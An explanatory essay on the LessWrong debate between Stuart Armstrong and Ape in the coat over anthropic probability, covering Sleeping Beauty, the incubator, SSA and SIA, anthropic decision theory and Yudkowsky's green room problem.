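# Ape in the coat and Stuart Armstrong on whether anthropic problems have probabilities

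## Sleeping Beauty and the dispute over anthropic probability

An anthropic problem is about what to believe when the number of observers in your position depends on the fact you are unsure of. Suppose one theory of the universe implies a trillion inhabited planets and another implies only one. The problem is whether your existence alone is evidence for the first theory. Cosmologists face questions like this, as do people who try to estimate how long humanity will last.

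Philosophers and mathematicians still disagree about the answer to even the simplest toy case. Two writers on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning, draw opposite lessons from this. Stuart Armstrong holds that probability cannot settle anthropic problems but a theory of decisions can. Ape in the coat, a pseudonymous author, holds that ordinary probability theory settles them and that the paradoxes come from misapplying it.

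### One coin, one or two wakings

In the toy case, Sleeping Beauty, researchers put a woman to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands Heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands Tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, and a drug in between erases her memory of Monday. She knows these rules in advance, but nobody tells her what day it is. When she wakes, what probability should she give to Heads? The philosopher Adam Elga put the question in this form in 2000. Winkler counted about a hundred articles on it in *The Sleeping Beauty Controversy* (2017).

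Halfers answer 1/2 because Beauty gave Heads 1/2 on Sunday and learns nothing new when she wakes, since she already knew that she would. Thirders answer 1/3 because, if the experiment is run 100 times, Beauty will wake about 150 times, about 50 of them after Heads.

Nobody disputes that, over many repetitions, half of the tosses land Heads and a third of the wakings follow Heads. Barlow (2025), in *Inference by Multiple Identical Observers*, describes the difficulty as how to get from either frequency to what Beauty should believe on one particular morning.

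Elga's own argument for 1/3 does not rely on counting. Suppose the researchers tell Beauty that it is Monday. They wake her on Monday whatever the coin does, so they could just as well toss it on Monday night, and she should give a fair coin that has not been tossed a 1/2 chance of landing Heads. So "Heads and Monday" is as probable as "Tails and Monday". Suppose instead they tell her that the coin landed Tails. She cannot tell the two wakings apart, so "Tails and Monday" is as probable as "Tails and Tuesday". These three possibilities are equally probable and are the only ones, so each has probability 1/3.

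Halfers disagree about how to resist this. David Lewis, the first to challenge Elga, held that Beauty should assign 1/2 to Heads on waking. She then assigns 1/4 each to Tails on Monday and Tails on Tuesday, so on learning that it is Monday she must raise Heads to (1/2)/(3/4) = 2/3. That is an odd probability to assign to Heads when the coin is fair and may not have been tossed yet. Double halfers keep Heads at 1/2 both before and after she learns the day, but to do so they have to change what conditional probability means.

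Winkler judges that the thirder view has become dominant, though the dispute continues. Ackermans (2026), in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, supposes that Beauty dreams and, while dreaming, assigns Heads a probability of 1/2. When the researchers wake her, she learns that they woke her today. She should then lower her probability for Heads below 1/2, according to principles that Lewis's followers accept.

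### One or two people

The halfer's short argument relies on Beauty having a settled opinion about the coin on Sunday. The incubator version involves no sleep or memory loss, and nobody in it has an earlier belief to keep. A machine tosses a fair coin and creates one person in Room 1 on Heads, or two people in identical rooms, Room 1 and Room 2, on Tails. Each person knows the rules and wonders how the coin landed.

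Armstrong (2011) sets out two competing general rules in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you reason as if chance had picked you from the observers of your kind who actually exist. You keep the probabilities an outsider would give the possible worlds, and divide each world's probability equally among the people in it. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), you reason as if chance had picked you from all possible observers in your position, so a world with more such observers gets more weight. If P(w) is the outsider's probability of world w and n(w) is the number of people in your position there, SSA gives every world that contains you a weight of P(w), and SIA gives it P(w) × n(w), rescaled so that the total is 1.

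| In the incubator version | SSA | SIA |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, and you are in Room 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Tails, and you are in Room 1 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Tails, and you are in Room 2 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Heads | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Heads, once you learn you are in Room 1 | 2/3 | 1/2 |

SSA gives the halfer's answer and SIA the thirder's. Both have strange consequences, which become more extreme as the number of people grows. If the machine creates a million people on Tails, SIA gives Heads a probability of about one in a million before anyone has observed anything. Barlow notes that, with some plausible extensions, this reasoning leads to certainty that the universe is infinite. Under SSA, the strange result comes later, when learning that you are in Room 1 favours the world with fewer people. The Doomsday argument uses the same reasoning, in which your early place in human history is supposed to show that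 history will be short.

SSA also requires deciding who counts as "of your kind", a group called the reference class. In the incubator the obvious choice is everyone the machine creates, but in cosmology there may not be an obvious one.

The axioms of probability allow both of these columns. Barlow builds a probability space in which each point records how the coin fell and where the observer is, and both columns are legitimate assignments on it.

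They disagree because three extra principles conflict, though each looks reasonable. The first is that your probability for the coin should match its objective chance. The second is that if you know which rooms are full but not which is yours, you should treat each full room as equally likely to be yours. The third is that a person who learns her room number and an outsider who learns that this room is occupied should agree about the coin, because neither would have anything to add if they telephoned each other.

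Barlow proves that no assignment satisfies all of these when the number of observers is uncertain. In the incubator, an outsider who finds Room 1 occupied keeps a probability of 1/2, because Room 1 is always occupied. SIA gives the same probability as the outsider's but violates the requirement to match objective chance. SSA meets that requirement but gives the Room 1 occupant a probability of 2/3.

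### Conservation of expected evidence

Ape in the coat thinks that a standard theorem does what the bare axioms seem unable to do. For a hypothesis H and a possible observation E,

P(H) = P(H|E)P(E) + P(H|not E)P(not E).

Your current probability for a claim equals the average of the probabilities you might have after seeing the evidence, weighted by how likely each one is. This is called conservation of expected evidence, or the martingale condition.

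If you think there is a 40% chance of dark clouds by noon, and you would put the chance of rain this afternoon at 60% with clouds and 10% without them, then your probability of rain now has to be 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.30. If seeing clouds would raise that probability, seeing none must lower it, so you cannot plan to become more confident of rain in both cases. If the evidence E was certain all along, so that P(E) = 1, the formula reduces to P(H) = P(H|E), and seeing E should not change your probability for the hypothesis H.

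Ape in the coat (2023), in *Conservation of Expected Evidence and Random Sampling in Anthropics*, applies this to the incubator by contrasting it with another case. Suppose there are two people however the coin lands. On Heads one of them, chosen at random, gets a blue jacket, and on Tails both do. If you find that you are wearing a jacket, that is evidence, because you might not have been, and the probability of Heads falls to (1/2 × 1/2)/(3/4) = 1/3. If you had found no jacket, it would have risen to 1. The weighted average is 1/3 × 3/4 + 1 × 1/4 = 1/2, as the theorem requires. Someone who guesses Tails whenever they have a jacket will be right two times in three.

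In the incubator experiment, you can never find that you do not exist, so your existence counts as an observation with probability 1, and the probability of Heads stays at 1/2. On this view, SSA and SIA each describe particular random processes. They are true of some set-ups and false of others, so it is a mistake to treat either as a general law. The test is whether the set-up includes a random selection that could have excluded you.

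That test is less neutral than it looks, because a thirder can deny that P(E) = 1. One commenter on LessWrong described the thirder's model as picking a room at random and finding it occupied. There are then four equally likely cases, two rooms for each side of the coin, and finding the room occupied rules out "Heads and Room 2". Ape in the coat correctly replies that nobody picks a room at random in the experiment. But the experiment also has no step that assigns "you" to one of the two rooms on Tails, and giving each of those rooms a probability of 1/4 requires such a step. Another commenter raised a similar objection about the jackets, supposing that the machine makes one person with a jacket and later one without. Ape in the coat still counts this as random sampling, provided that you were not bound to be the person with the jacket. That answer depends heavily on the proviso, which the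 theorem does not establish.

The original version, with the drug, raises a different worry. The theorem compares your belief now with your belief at some later point, and Winkler argues that you must be able to recognise that point when it comes. In his example, Fred lies in bed without a clock, waiting to hear whether snow will close the schools. If it will, a siren sounds at seven sharp. Fred starts at 1/2, and his estimate falls as the silence goes on, to perhaps 1/3 by 6:59. He knows in advance that at 6:59 he will think a snow day less likely than he does now. He is making no mistake, because he will not know that it is 6:59. Beauty may likewise be unable to recognise Monday when she wakes. If so, she need not keep her Sunday belief on waking, and the halfer's short argument is weaker than it first seems.

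### The two authors

Armstrong's work on the subject goes back furthest. LessWrong's *Anthropics* page lists his six-part series on "anthropic decision theory", posted daily from 1 to 6 November 2011. The series accompanies his paper of the same year, which he revised in 2017. In the paper, he declines to choose between SSA and SIA and calls probability "the wrong tool" for these cases. He replaces it with a rule for choosing actions that requires only the probabilities an outsider would give and an account of what the people involved care about. He returned to the theme in a 2012 post, *Why (anthropic) probability isn't enough*, and in later posts.

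Ape in the coat began a series on anthropics in August 2023 with *Anthropical Motte and Bailey in two versions of Sleeping Beauty*. The title refers to a debating habit in which someone makes a bold claim (the bailey) and retreats to a safe one (the motte) when challenged. Here the safe claim is that two thirds of wakings follow Tails, and the bold claim is that waking gives Beauty evidence that this particular coin landed Tails.

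Ape in the coat accepts the safe claim and simulates it. In 100,000 computer runs, Heads accounted for about 33% of wakings and about 50% of experiments. A biased coin that really did land Tails two times in three would separate the two claims. Counting wakings would then give Heads only 1/5, since three runs would yield on average one waking after Heads and four after Tails. Thirders say 1/3, so they cannot be asserting both claims. I think some informal arguments do slide from one claim to the other, but a careful thirder need not. As a commenter replied, nobody thinks an outsider should give Heads on a fair coin anything but 1/2, and the thirder's number concerns what to believe in *this awakening*.

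The same post also criticizes Elga's proof. "Tails and Monday" and "Tails and Tuesday" both happen to the same woman in the same run of the experiment, so Ape in the coat denies that they are mutually exclusive outcomes whose probabilities add up. Barlow's construction is a fair answer to this. Although both days occur, it is only one of them each time Beauty wakes, and a probability space that records her location can treat them as mutually exclusive without breaking any axiom. Ape in the coat gives Heads a probability of 1/2 in both versions. Learning that it is Monday leaves that probability at 1/2, but learning that you are in Room 1 of the incubator raises it to 2/3.

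Ape in the coat and Stuart Armstrong disagree about whether Heads has a correct probability, for someone inside such an experiment, before anyone specifies what that person wants or has to choose. Ape in the coat thinks it does, and that the number follows from describing the experiment properly and working out which observations could have turned out otherwise. Decisions are then an application of that probability. Armstrong thinks that the usual reasons for insisting on one number no longer hold when there may be several of you, and that the question with a definite answer is what to do.

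Ape in the coat states the thesis most directly in *Anthropical Paradoxes are Paradoxes of Probability Theory*, the fourth post in the series, published on 6 December 2023. The post responds to an argument that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, made in 2009 using the green room problem, in which copies of a person wake in green or red rooms and those in green rooms decide on a collective bet. Yudkowsky concluded from the puzzle that one should not update on anthropic evidence. Ape in the coat replies that the update is sound and that people connect it to the bet incorrectly. The post does not name Armstrong, but the claims of the series as a whole conflict with his. The conflict became explicit only in 2026, when Ape in the coat disputed Armstrong's new posts about a person who is duplicated. In the comments under one of them, *Simplifying the anthropic impossibility result*, Armstrong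 returned to what he called his "old conclusion", that decision theory is more fundamental than probability theory, and linked to the 2011 paper.

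## Armstrong's case for answering with decisions

Different tests give the same probability for an ordinary coin. You can count how often it lands Heads, check whether a forecaster who says 1/2 is right half the time, or look for bets that a bookmaker could use to exploit anyone who believes a different probability. Armstrong's case starts from what happens to these tests when one person wakes twice.

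Each test then needs an extra instruction. A forecaster who says 1/2 should be right half the time, but Armstrong asks whether that means in half of her estimates or in half of the experiments. The bookmaker uses a Dutch book, a set of bets that someone would accept one by one although together they guarantee a loss. Some philosophers have used Dutch books to argue for the thirder view. But if the coin lands Tails, Beauty bets on Monday and again on Tuesday, and the two losses fall on one person only if each waking Beauty counts the other's money as her own. Armstrong concludes that the problem is more than a gap between betting odds and beliefs, because the strongest arguments for having one probability in the first place no longer apply.

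This is a serious problem for anyone who defends 1/2 or 1/3 by pointing to frequencies or bets. It is less of a problem for Ape in the coat, whose argument starts from the structure of the experiment.

### How the rule works

Armstrong's anthropic decision theory (ADT) uses only the outsider's probabilities, each person's aims, and the fact that the copies think alike, all of which halfers and thirders already agree on. Beauty first works out whose decisions are linked to hers. Two identical Beauties who face the same offer will both accept or both refuse, so she can rule out the outcomes in which they differ. This leaves a choice between "we all accept" and "we all refuse". She works out how good each option would be in each possible world, weights the results by the outsider's probabilities, and takes the better option, without needing a probability that today is Monday.

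Armstrong calls a restriction on joint decisions a "linking". ADT relies on self-confirming linkings, meaning that if both people believe one, their choices make it true. For identical copies, "We will choose the same" is self-confirming, but "We will choose differently" is not, because both copies would reason from it in the same way and end up choosing the same. An ADT agent accepts a self-confirming linking with anyone who would also accept it, then maximises expected utility assuming that it holds.

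Followers of causal decision theory, who count only what their own act brings about, will object that Beauty's choice on Monday does not cause her choice on Tuesday. Armstrong answers by asking what Beauty would want on Sunday. She knows that every later waking will follow the same policy, so she would judge a policy by its results in all of them and, if she can, commit in advance to the best one. The incubator problem has no one in the position of Beauty on Sunday, so Armstrong adds the principle that a problem's origin should not affect the decision if the people, choices, probabilities and consequences are the same. The people in the rooms should then choose as an earlier person would have wanted.

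### The price of a coupon

Suppose that each time Beauty wakes, a machine offers her a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed Tails. Call the price x. On Heads she buys one coupon and loses x. On Tails she buys two and gains 1 − x on each. If she adds up her gains over wakings, the expected value of buying is

1/2 × (−x) + 1/2 × 2(1 − x) = 1 − 3x/2,

so she should buy at any price below 2/3 of a pound. If she averages over wakings instead, it is

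1/2 × (−x) + 1/2 × (1 − x) = 1/2 − x,

and she should stop at 1/2. At a price of 60p, the Beauty who adds expects to gain 10p and the Beauty who averages expects to lose 10p.

A thirder who considers only the coupon in front of her would also pay up to 2/3, since she thinks Tails has a probability of 2/3. A halfer who does the same would pay up to 1/2. The two methods of counting gains therefore give the same prices as the two camps, although both methods use a probability of 1/2 for Tails.

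For the same reason, nobody can infer Beauty's beliefs from the price she pays. A halfer who takes both Tails purchases into account does the first sum above and pays up to 2/3, like a thirder. A thirder who takes both into account would pay up to 4/5, and she would lose money because she has counted the second waking in both her probability and her winnings. At 75p a coupon, for example, one Heads run and one Tails run would cost her £2.25 for three coupons and return £2.

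### What Beauty cares about

Armstrong points out that the story of Sleeping Beauty does not specify how she values her other wakings, so averaging over them is less odd than it may seem. Because she loses her memory between wakings, the Monday Beauty might refuse to give up one chocolate so that the Tuesday Beauty can have three. In the incubator problem, the two people may feel no loyalty to each other. Armstrong works through several kinds of person, and each reaches a definite price.

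| What each Beauty cares about | Value on Heads | Value on Tails | Highest price |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cause that the money will serve, or everyone's total welfare | −x | 2(1 − x) | 2/3 |
| The average welfare of the copies | −x | 1 − x | 1/2 |
| Herself on Tails, and whoever exists on Heads | −x | 1 − x | 1/2 |
| Only the particular person she is, who has half a chance of existing on Heads | −x/2 | 1 − x | 2/3 |

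On Armstrong's account, thirders and halfers need not disagree about any hidden fact. Their prices differ because they value the copies differently, and once someone specifies those values, the decision doesn't require an anthropic probability.

The parallel extends to a known weakness of SSA, its dependence on the reference class. Suppose that Beauty averages welfare over her copies and ten other people. On Tails, the gain from two coupons is now averaged over twelve people, and on Heads the loss from one is averaged over eleven. Her highest price rises from 1/2 to about 0.65, and it approaches 2/3 as the number of other people grows. SSA's probability of Tails takes these same values when the other people are added to the reference class. Such dependence looks arbitrary in a belief about a coin, but it is much less surprising that a decision should depend on whom you care about.

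Armstrong treats the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "presumptuous philosopher" in the same way. In one theory, the universe contains a trillion observers, and in another it contains a trillion trillion trillion. Before physicists can run an experiment to test the theories, a philosopher who uses SIA announces that the larger universe is almost certain. Suppose there is one such philosopher in the small universe and a trillion trillion in the large one. Under ADT, a philosopher who counts only a single person's winnings in either universe will bet at even odds. One who cares about everybody's total welfare will accept odds of a trillion trillion to one on the large universe, even without being sure which universe is real, because a trillion trillion philosophers win if it is the large one.

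The Doomsday argument becomes a question about average welfare. Suppose humanity has an even chance of surviving a coming danger, and will number a trillion people in total if it does and 100 billion if it does not. Someone who wants to raise average welfare can have £1 if humanity survives, or £1 if an unrelated fair coin lands Heads. They should value the coin bet 5.5 times as highly, because a pound raises the average more in a smaller population. They still give survival a probability of exactly 1/2, though their preference could look like a belief that doom is near.

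The weakest part of the scheme is its treatment of selfishness. The last two rows of the table both describe selfish people, but they differ over whether someone exactly like you, existing in your place, would count as you. This is close to the question that originally divided halfers and thirders, except that it is now a question about values. Armstrong accepts that selfishness is not a stable idea here. If a machine copies you and destroys the original, most people would call that transport and would care about the copy, so it is hard to see why you should stop caring about one of the two when both survive. But selfish people still have to decide what to pay for the coupon, and ADT cannot give them a price until they decide who counts as them.

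Armstrong offers ADT as a practical proposal that lets the people who follow it make certain gains, not as the ideal decision theory. It runs into difficulty when those people are not identical. Suppose each Beauty has an independent 50% chance of liking the coupon's colour enough to value it at 5p more. If the coupon costs less than 2/3 of a pound, or more than 5p above that, the two can still rely on making the same choice. Between those prices, the belief that they will choose alike is no longer self-confirming, and neither buys. More generally, people who could all gain from cooperating may disagree over who should get most of the gain, so ADT needs a separate, agreed way of dividing it.

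### Trouble for every probability rule

The coupon shows that Beauty can manage without an anthropic probability. In a 2018 post, *Paradoxes in all anthropic probabilities*, Armstrong went further and argued that every rule for calculating such a probability breaks a requirement that probabilities should meet.

The case against SIA uses a delayed duplication. Someone tosses a coin and, on Tails, immediately duplicates you and puts the duplicate in a separate room. On Heads they wait a minute before doing the same. During that minute there are two of you on Tails and one on Heads, so SIA gives Tails a probability of 2/3. Afterwards there are two of you either way, and the probability drops to 1/2. This violates conservation of expected evidence, because you know in advance when the probability will drop, although you will learn nothing about the coin in the meantime.

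One problem with SSA is that your actions can reverse the odds on a coin toss that is already over. Suppose a machine makes one copy of you on Heads and 100 on Tails, and you know that you are the last copy it made. SSA then favours Heads by 100 to 1, since you were certain to be last if there was only one copy and had a one in 100 chance of it otherwise. You can now pull a lever that will create 9,999 more copies if the coin landed Heads and do nothing if it landed Tails. If you pull it, you are one of 10,000 copies on Heads and still one of 100 on Tails, so the odds become 100 to 1 in favour of Tails. As one commenter pointed out, this requires a reference class that includes the later copies, and a narrower class would avoid the result. SSA itself does not determine which class to use.

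The post also covers full non-indexical conditioning (FNC), the rule that you update on the fact that somebody with exactly your experiences exists. Suppose there is one copy of you on Heads and two on Tails, and each copy then sees a series of random 0s and 1s. At first the copies are indistinguishable and somebody with your experiences exists either way, so the probability of Tails is 1/2. After one digit, the chance that somebody has seen what you saw is 1/2 on Heads and 3/4 on Tails, so the probability of Tails rises to 3/5. It keeps rising towards 2/3 as more digits appear, whatever they are.

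The best reply in the comments about the delayed duplication is that conservation of expected evidence has a standard exception for people who expect to lose information. A person about to be duplicated is one of them, because she knows now that she is the original and later she will not. Being a duplicate during that minute would imply Tails, so Heads should become less likely once she can no longer rule out being one. If she gives herself a 2/3 chance of being the original, and Heads a 1/2 chance if she is, then the probability of Heads is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, which is the SIA answer.

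Armstrong answered that everyone knows the toss is in the past, and that both copies remember everything the original knew. If that knowledge mattered, they could adopt their past self's perspective and use it. The commenter replied that they cannot, because neither knows whether the remembered person was her own past self or only the person she was copied from. The theorem cannot settle this exchange, because it assumes one continuous believer whose earlier and later opinions we can compare. The commenter's reply shows that SIA's prediction is less absurd than it first looks. But anyone who relies on that reply accepts that a familiar rule of probability does not apply unchanged when a person is copied, which is part of what Armstrong wanted.

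Other readers found the paradoxes mild. One observed that our choices already affect how likely we think past events are. Whether you stretch your arm in ten minutes depends on the state of the world now, so choosing to stretch it tells you something about that earlier state. The lever is stranger because the coin had no influence on whether you would pull it. Still, the same reader thought a believer in SSA could accept the result, and saw nothing incoherent in expecting to have a different opinion later. Armstrong asked in response what someone should do if they give 2:1 odds now and know they will give 1:1 in a minute. If they would not force their later self to stick to 2:1, it is unclear why they trust those odds now.

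### From no answer to several answers

Armstrong soon softened this conclusion in *Anthropic probabilities* (January 2019). He wrote that he had previously thought there was no answer to the question of anthropic probability and that ADT was "the only way to go". He now thought there were several answers, because people had been asking several different questions.

Suppose each experiment in a long series creates either a small universe with one copy of you or a large one with 99, with equal probability. The proportion of your copies in large universes will be 99/100, as under SIA. Of the universes that contain you, half will be large, as under SSA. Of the universes that contain someone with exactly your experiences so far, the proportion that are large matches the FNC answer, which starts at a half and climbs towards 99/100 as the copies' experiences diverge.

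In everyday problems these ways of counting agree, which is why each can seem to be what "probability" really means. Armstrong later gave the example of a dark tunnel with 99 cars in the right lane and one in the left. A driver who can't see which lane they are in should give the left lane a probability of 1%, whether they count all possible drivers together or take the proportion in each possible world and then average. The methods agree here because both lanes exist in every world that contains the tunnel. They give different answers about whether the universe is large or small, because each possible world has only one of the two sizes.

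On this view, the paradoxes of 2018 arise because "exact copies of me" refers to a different group after each new experience, and the number of copies can change over time. A predictable shift in the answer therefore reflects a change in the question. Decision theory still has a special role, because a person's aims determine which question matters. Someone who adds up gains needs to know where most of the copies are, and someone who averages them needs to know what kind of universe they are in. The change in Armstrong's view brings him closer to Ape in the coat, who also keeps the two frequencies apart. But Ape in the coat thinks that only one of them is Beauty's probability for the coin, while Armstrong sees no reason to call either one the probability.

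By 2021 Armstrong had narrowed the problem further. Armstrong (2021), in *SIA is basically just Bayesian updating on existence*, argued that anthropic reasoning is mostly ordinary updating as long as no universe contains an exact duplicate of you. If theory i has a prior probability pᵢ and gives you a chance qᵢ of existing, then SIA gives it

pᵢqᵢ / (p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + …),

which is the result an outsider would get on hearing that you exist. If two theories start out equally likely, and one gives you a 10% chance of existing and the other 40%, they end at 20% and 80%. A theory gets no credit merely for having a large population. A billion extra people on a distant planet count in its favour only if whatever put them there also made your existence more likely.

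Armstrong uses an example with a cake to show how normal anthropic problems are. A coin is equally likely to be fair, to land Heads three times in four, or to land Tails three times in four. Someone tosses it and covers it, you eat a slice of cake, and then you see that it landed Tails. The three possibilities now have probabilities of 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2, so the chance of Tails on the next toss is 7/12. Then you learn that if the coin had landed Heads, the cake would have contained poison and you would have died before seeing the result. This makes the problem anthropic, but it should not change your answer. If many people did the experiment and the survivors tossed their coins again, about 7/12 of those tosses would land Tails. The answer is also the same if, instead of the cake, there is a machine that creates you only if the coin lands Tails.

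When a reader asked that year whether SIA was simply true, Armstrong said he leaned towards it for conventional anthropic problems but thought other rules applied better to particular questions and to duplicates. Ape in the coat can accept the treatment of the cake, since you might well have died before seeing the coin. The incubator is harder because Armstrong's formula requires the chance that you exist on Heads and the chance that you exist on Tails, and the description of the machine gives neither. Ape in the coat and the thirders already disagree about those two chances.

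## Ape in the coat's solution to the green room problem, and the replies to it

The incubator problem leaves open how likely you were to exist if the coin landed Heads or Tails. Ape in the coat fills such gaps by looking at how the experiment treats people, and updates on an observation only if you could have observed something else. The blue jacket might have gone to someone else, so finding yourself in it lowers the probability of Heads to 1/3. If the experimenters instead decide before the toss that you will get a jacket, and the coin determines only whether the other person gets one too, you could not have found yourself without a jacket, so the probability of Heads stays at 1/2. In 100 runs, you would have a jacket every time, and guessing Tails would be right only about 50 times.

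The phrase "could have shown you something else" can be misleading, because nobody observes their own death. In another of Ape in the coat's examples, the experimenters create two people and, on Heads, kill one of them at random. A survivor should lower the probability of Heads to 1/3, even if the victim never woke up. So the rule applies because fewer people may survive than the experimenters created, not because of what anyone experiences.

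Waking can also be evidence in a version of Sleeping Beauty with two volunteers and no amnesia drug. If the coin lands Heads, the researchers choose one volunteer at random, put her to sleep and wake her. If it lands Tails, they do this to both. A volunteer who wakes should give Heads a probability of 1/3, because the researchers might have left her out if the coin had landed Heads.

### Twenty rooms and one bet

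In Yudkowsky's green room problem, following this rule seems to lose money. An experimenter tosses a coin and makes twenty copies of you, each in a green or a red room. The experimenter then asks everyone in a green room whether to accept a collective bet, which pays $1 for each person in a green room and takes $3 for each person in a red one. The bet goes ahead only if all of them say Yes. You care equally about all the copies.

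| Coin | Green rooms | Red rooms | Result for the group if the bet goes ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 18 | 2 | 18 × $1 − 2 × $3 = +$12 |
| Tails | 2 | 18 | 2 × $1 − 18 × $3 = −$52 |

Before the experiment, the expected value of Yes is 1/2 × 12 − 1/2 × 52 = −$20, so you want your copies to refuse. Then you wake in a green room rather than a red one, which is nine times as likely on Heads as on Tails, so you raise the probability of Heads to 90%. The expected value of Yes is now 0.9 × 12 − 0.1 × 52 = +$5.60. If everyone in a green room reasons like this, they all accept, and the group loses an average of $20 per run.

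Yudkowsky had first suspected that the conflict came from counting the copies' winnings twice. To rule this out, he imagined someone who cares only about paperclips and is offered a bet that creates one on Heads and destroys three on Tails. Before the experiment, this person expects to lose one paperclip by saying Yes, but after seeing green they expect to gain 0.6, so the conflict remains. Yudkowsky concluded that a reasoner who foresaw this would change itself so that it no longer updated on anthropic evidence.

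A commenter called Psy-Kosh then restated the problem without copies. Twenty ordinary people meet and agree on a strategy. A coin flip decides whether they will draw from a bucket with 18 green marbles and 2 red ones or one with the opposite mix. Each person draws one marble and hides it, and everyone with a green marble gets the same offer as before. The numbers are the same as in the original problem, and Yudkowsky accepted that the two problems looked equivalent. He also accepted that anyone who draws green should be 90% sure of the mostly green bucket. So if the conflict is a reason to stop updating on the colour of a room, it is also a reason to stop updating on the colour of a marble, and few people would accept that.

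In *Anthropical Paradoxes are Paradoxes of Probability Theory*, Ape in the coat (2023) concludes that the puzzle belongs to probability theory in general, and that people notice it more in anthropic settings because the word "I" causes confusion there.

The marble version shows that the conflict can arise without copies, but it shows less about other anthropic problems. The green room problem has twenty people however the coin lands, so SIA gives Heads 90%, and so does SSA if its reference class includes all twenty. The incubator has no marble version that both sides would accept, because building one means deciding whether a random draw put you in your room. Ape in the coat acknowledged in the comments that people may disagree about the right set of outcomes when the number of people varies, but said the green room problem is not such a case.

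### "I" and the Decider

Ape in the coat's solution keeps the update and puts the mistake in the step from the update to the bet. It uses two conditional probabilities:

P(Heads | I see green) = (18/20 × 1/2) / (1/2) = 0.9

P(Heads | someone sees green) = (1 × 1/2) / 1 = 1/2

Somebody sees green however the coin lands, and the people who see green answer the collective bet. Ape in the coat calls whoever has this role the Decider. "I" refers to a person who may see green or red, while the Decider always sees green and so learns nothing from it. You may be both on a particular occasion. Ape in the coat compares this to two visitors who meet in a room that one chose at random and the other was always going to enter. They can draw different conclusions from being there.

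Suppose each person also guesses how the coin landed, and personally wins $10 if right or loses $10 if wrong. When you see green, you use 90% as the probability of Heads for this bet, so you guess Heads and expect to win 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = $8. You use 1/2 for the collective bet and refuse it. If those who see red guess Tails, the group makes 18 correct guesses and 2 wrong ones in every run, for a total of $160. People who used 90% for both bets would also accept the collective bet, lowering the group's average total to $140. Someone who used 1/2 for both would have no reason to guess Heads over Tails.

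Both formulas are correct, but using the second one's answer of 1/2 for the collective bet needs a justification beyond the fact that someone always sees green. If you see green, you know more than that someone sees green, and a person normally reasons from everything they know. When asked directly, Ape in the coat says that the personal probability of Heads after seeing green is 0.9.

A commenter on dadadarren's later post, *The Perspective-based Explanation to the Reflective Inconsistency Paradox* (January 2024), comes close to providing one by counting runs of the marble game. In 100 runs, a given player draws green in about 45 Heads runs and 5 Tails runs. If everyone with green says Yes, the group gains 45 × 12 − 5 × 52 = $280 in those 50 runs, or $5.60 per run. But the same player draws red in about 5 Heads runs and 45 Tails runs, and the players with green accept the bet in those runs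 too. The group loses $2,280 there, so over all 100 runs it loses $2,000, or $20 per run. The $5.60 gain is correct for the runs in which the player draws green, but a general policy of saying Yes also affects the other runs.

Another commenter proposed a simpler version that leaves out those other runs. It has one room and two random variables, a coin and a colour. The colour is green 90% of the time on Heads and 10% on Tails. The commenter argued that, as in the original, a bet with a negative expected value becomes worth taking once you see green. Ape in the coat replied that this was like tossing a coin, seeing Heads, and wishing you had bet on it. That reply is fair if the bet pays according to the colour, as the commenter's wording suggested.

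Suppose instead that the bet wins $1 on Heads and loses $3 on Tails. Seeing green then raises its expected value from −$1 to +$0.60. Accepting the bet after seeing green doesn't conflict with your earlier plan, because you would already have planned to do so. Accepting only when you see green earns an average of 0.45 × 1 − 0.05 × 3 = $0.30 per run. The conflict arises only if other people can accept the bet when you see red.

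A reader of Yudkowsky's original problem suggested a way to make the Decider's 1/2 an ordinary probability. Suppose the experimenter picks one person at random from those who see green, and only that person's answer counts. If you are picked, that is further evidence, because your chance was 1/18 on Heads and 1/2 on Tails. Seeing green favoured Heads by 9 to 1, and being picked favours Tails by 9 to 1, so the probability given everything you know is 1/2 again. If everyone who sees green is certain to give the same answer, picking one of them doesn't change the result.

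Yudkowsky had heard a similar suggestion from Bostrom, who proposed dividing responsibility for the outcome among those who choose it. With the dollar bet, each person's share of a Yes is then worth 0.9 × 12/18 − 0.1 × 52/2 = −$2. Yudkowsky's first reaction was "Ewwww", but the calculation gives the right decision.

### Who "I" refers to

One commenter objected that the solution treats "I" as a random sample from the twenty people without saying so, and asked why a question about your own belief should come with a reward for the whole group. Ape in the coat replied that the assumption was not hidden. If you were always going to see green, you should not update and there is no paradox. The interesting case is the one where you might have seen red. On the reward, Ape in the coat said that probability theory should be able to handle any kind of bet, and that this one had apparently produced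 a paradox.

That answer works for the marbles, because each person draws one. It is less clear whether it works for the copies, because the experimenter makes one in each room and nobody shuffles them afterwards. Saying that you might have woken in a red room already assumes something about which copy you could have been.

dadadarren presses a related objection. Since at least *Anthropic Reasoning and Perspective-Based Arguments* (2020), dadadarren has defended an approach that takes the first-person perspective as basic and does not try to define "I" in other terms. On this view, an outsider who learns that some unspecified participant has a green marble still gives the mostly green bucket 1/2, while a participant who draws green gives it 90%. The paradox makes its plan from the outsider's perspective and then revises the plan from the participant's. Ape in the coat replied that they were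 doing "basically the same thing", except that Ape in the coat explains a difference in perspective by the different outcomes that people could have observed.

In a comment on the same post, the statistician Radford Neal gives an example that supports Ape in the coat on this point. An outsider knows that only one participant has blonde hair, a red shirt and a bruised right thumb, and asks whether that participant has a green ball. If the answer is yes, the outsider should also move to 90%. The update therefore works without a first-person perspective, as long as the question is about a particular person who wasn't chosen for the colour of their ball.

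But the example is awkward for the Decider. Neal adds that an outsider who could control the bet on the group's behalf should now accept it. Accepting only when this participant had green would earn the group 0.45 × 12 − 0.05 × 52 = $2.80 per run. The bet is still collective and someone still always sees green, yet 90% is the right probability to use. Unlike the participant in the original game, the outsider can stop the bet when the chosen participant has red.

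dadadarren also complains that Ape in the coat works backwards from the bet to the probability, which is "fitting theory to results". Ape in the coat replied that both probabilities exist before anyone offers a bet, and that the bet only determines which is relevant. Choosing between them is no more arbitrary than saying that the sky is blue by day and black at night, once you have checked the time.

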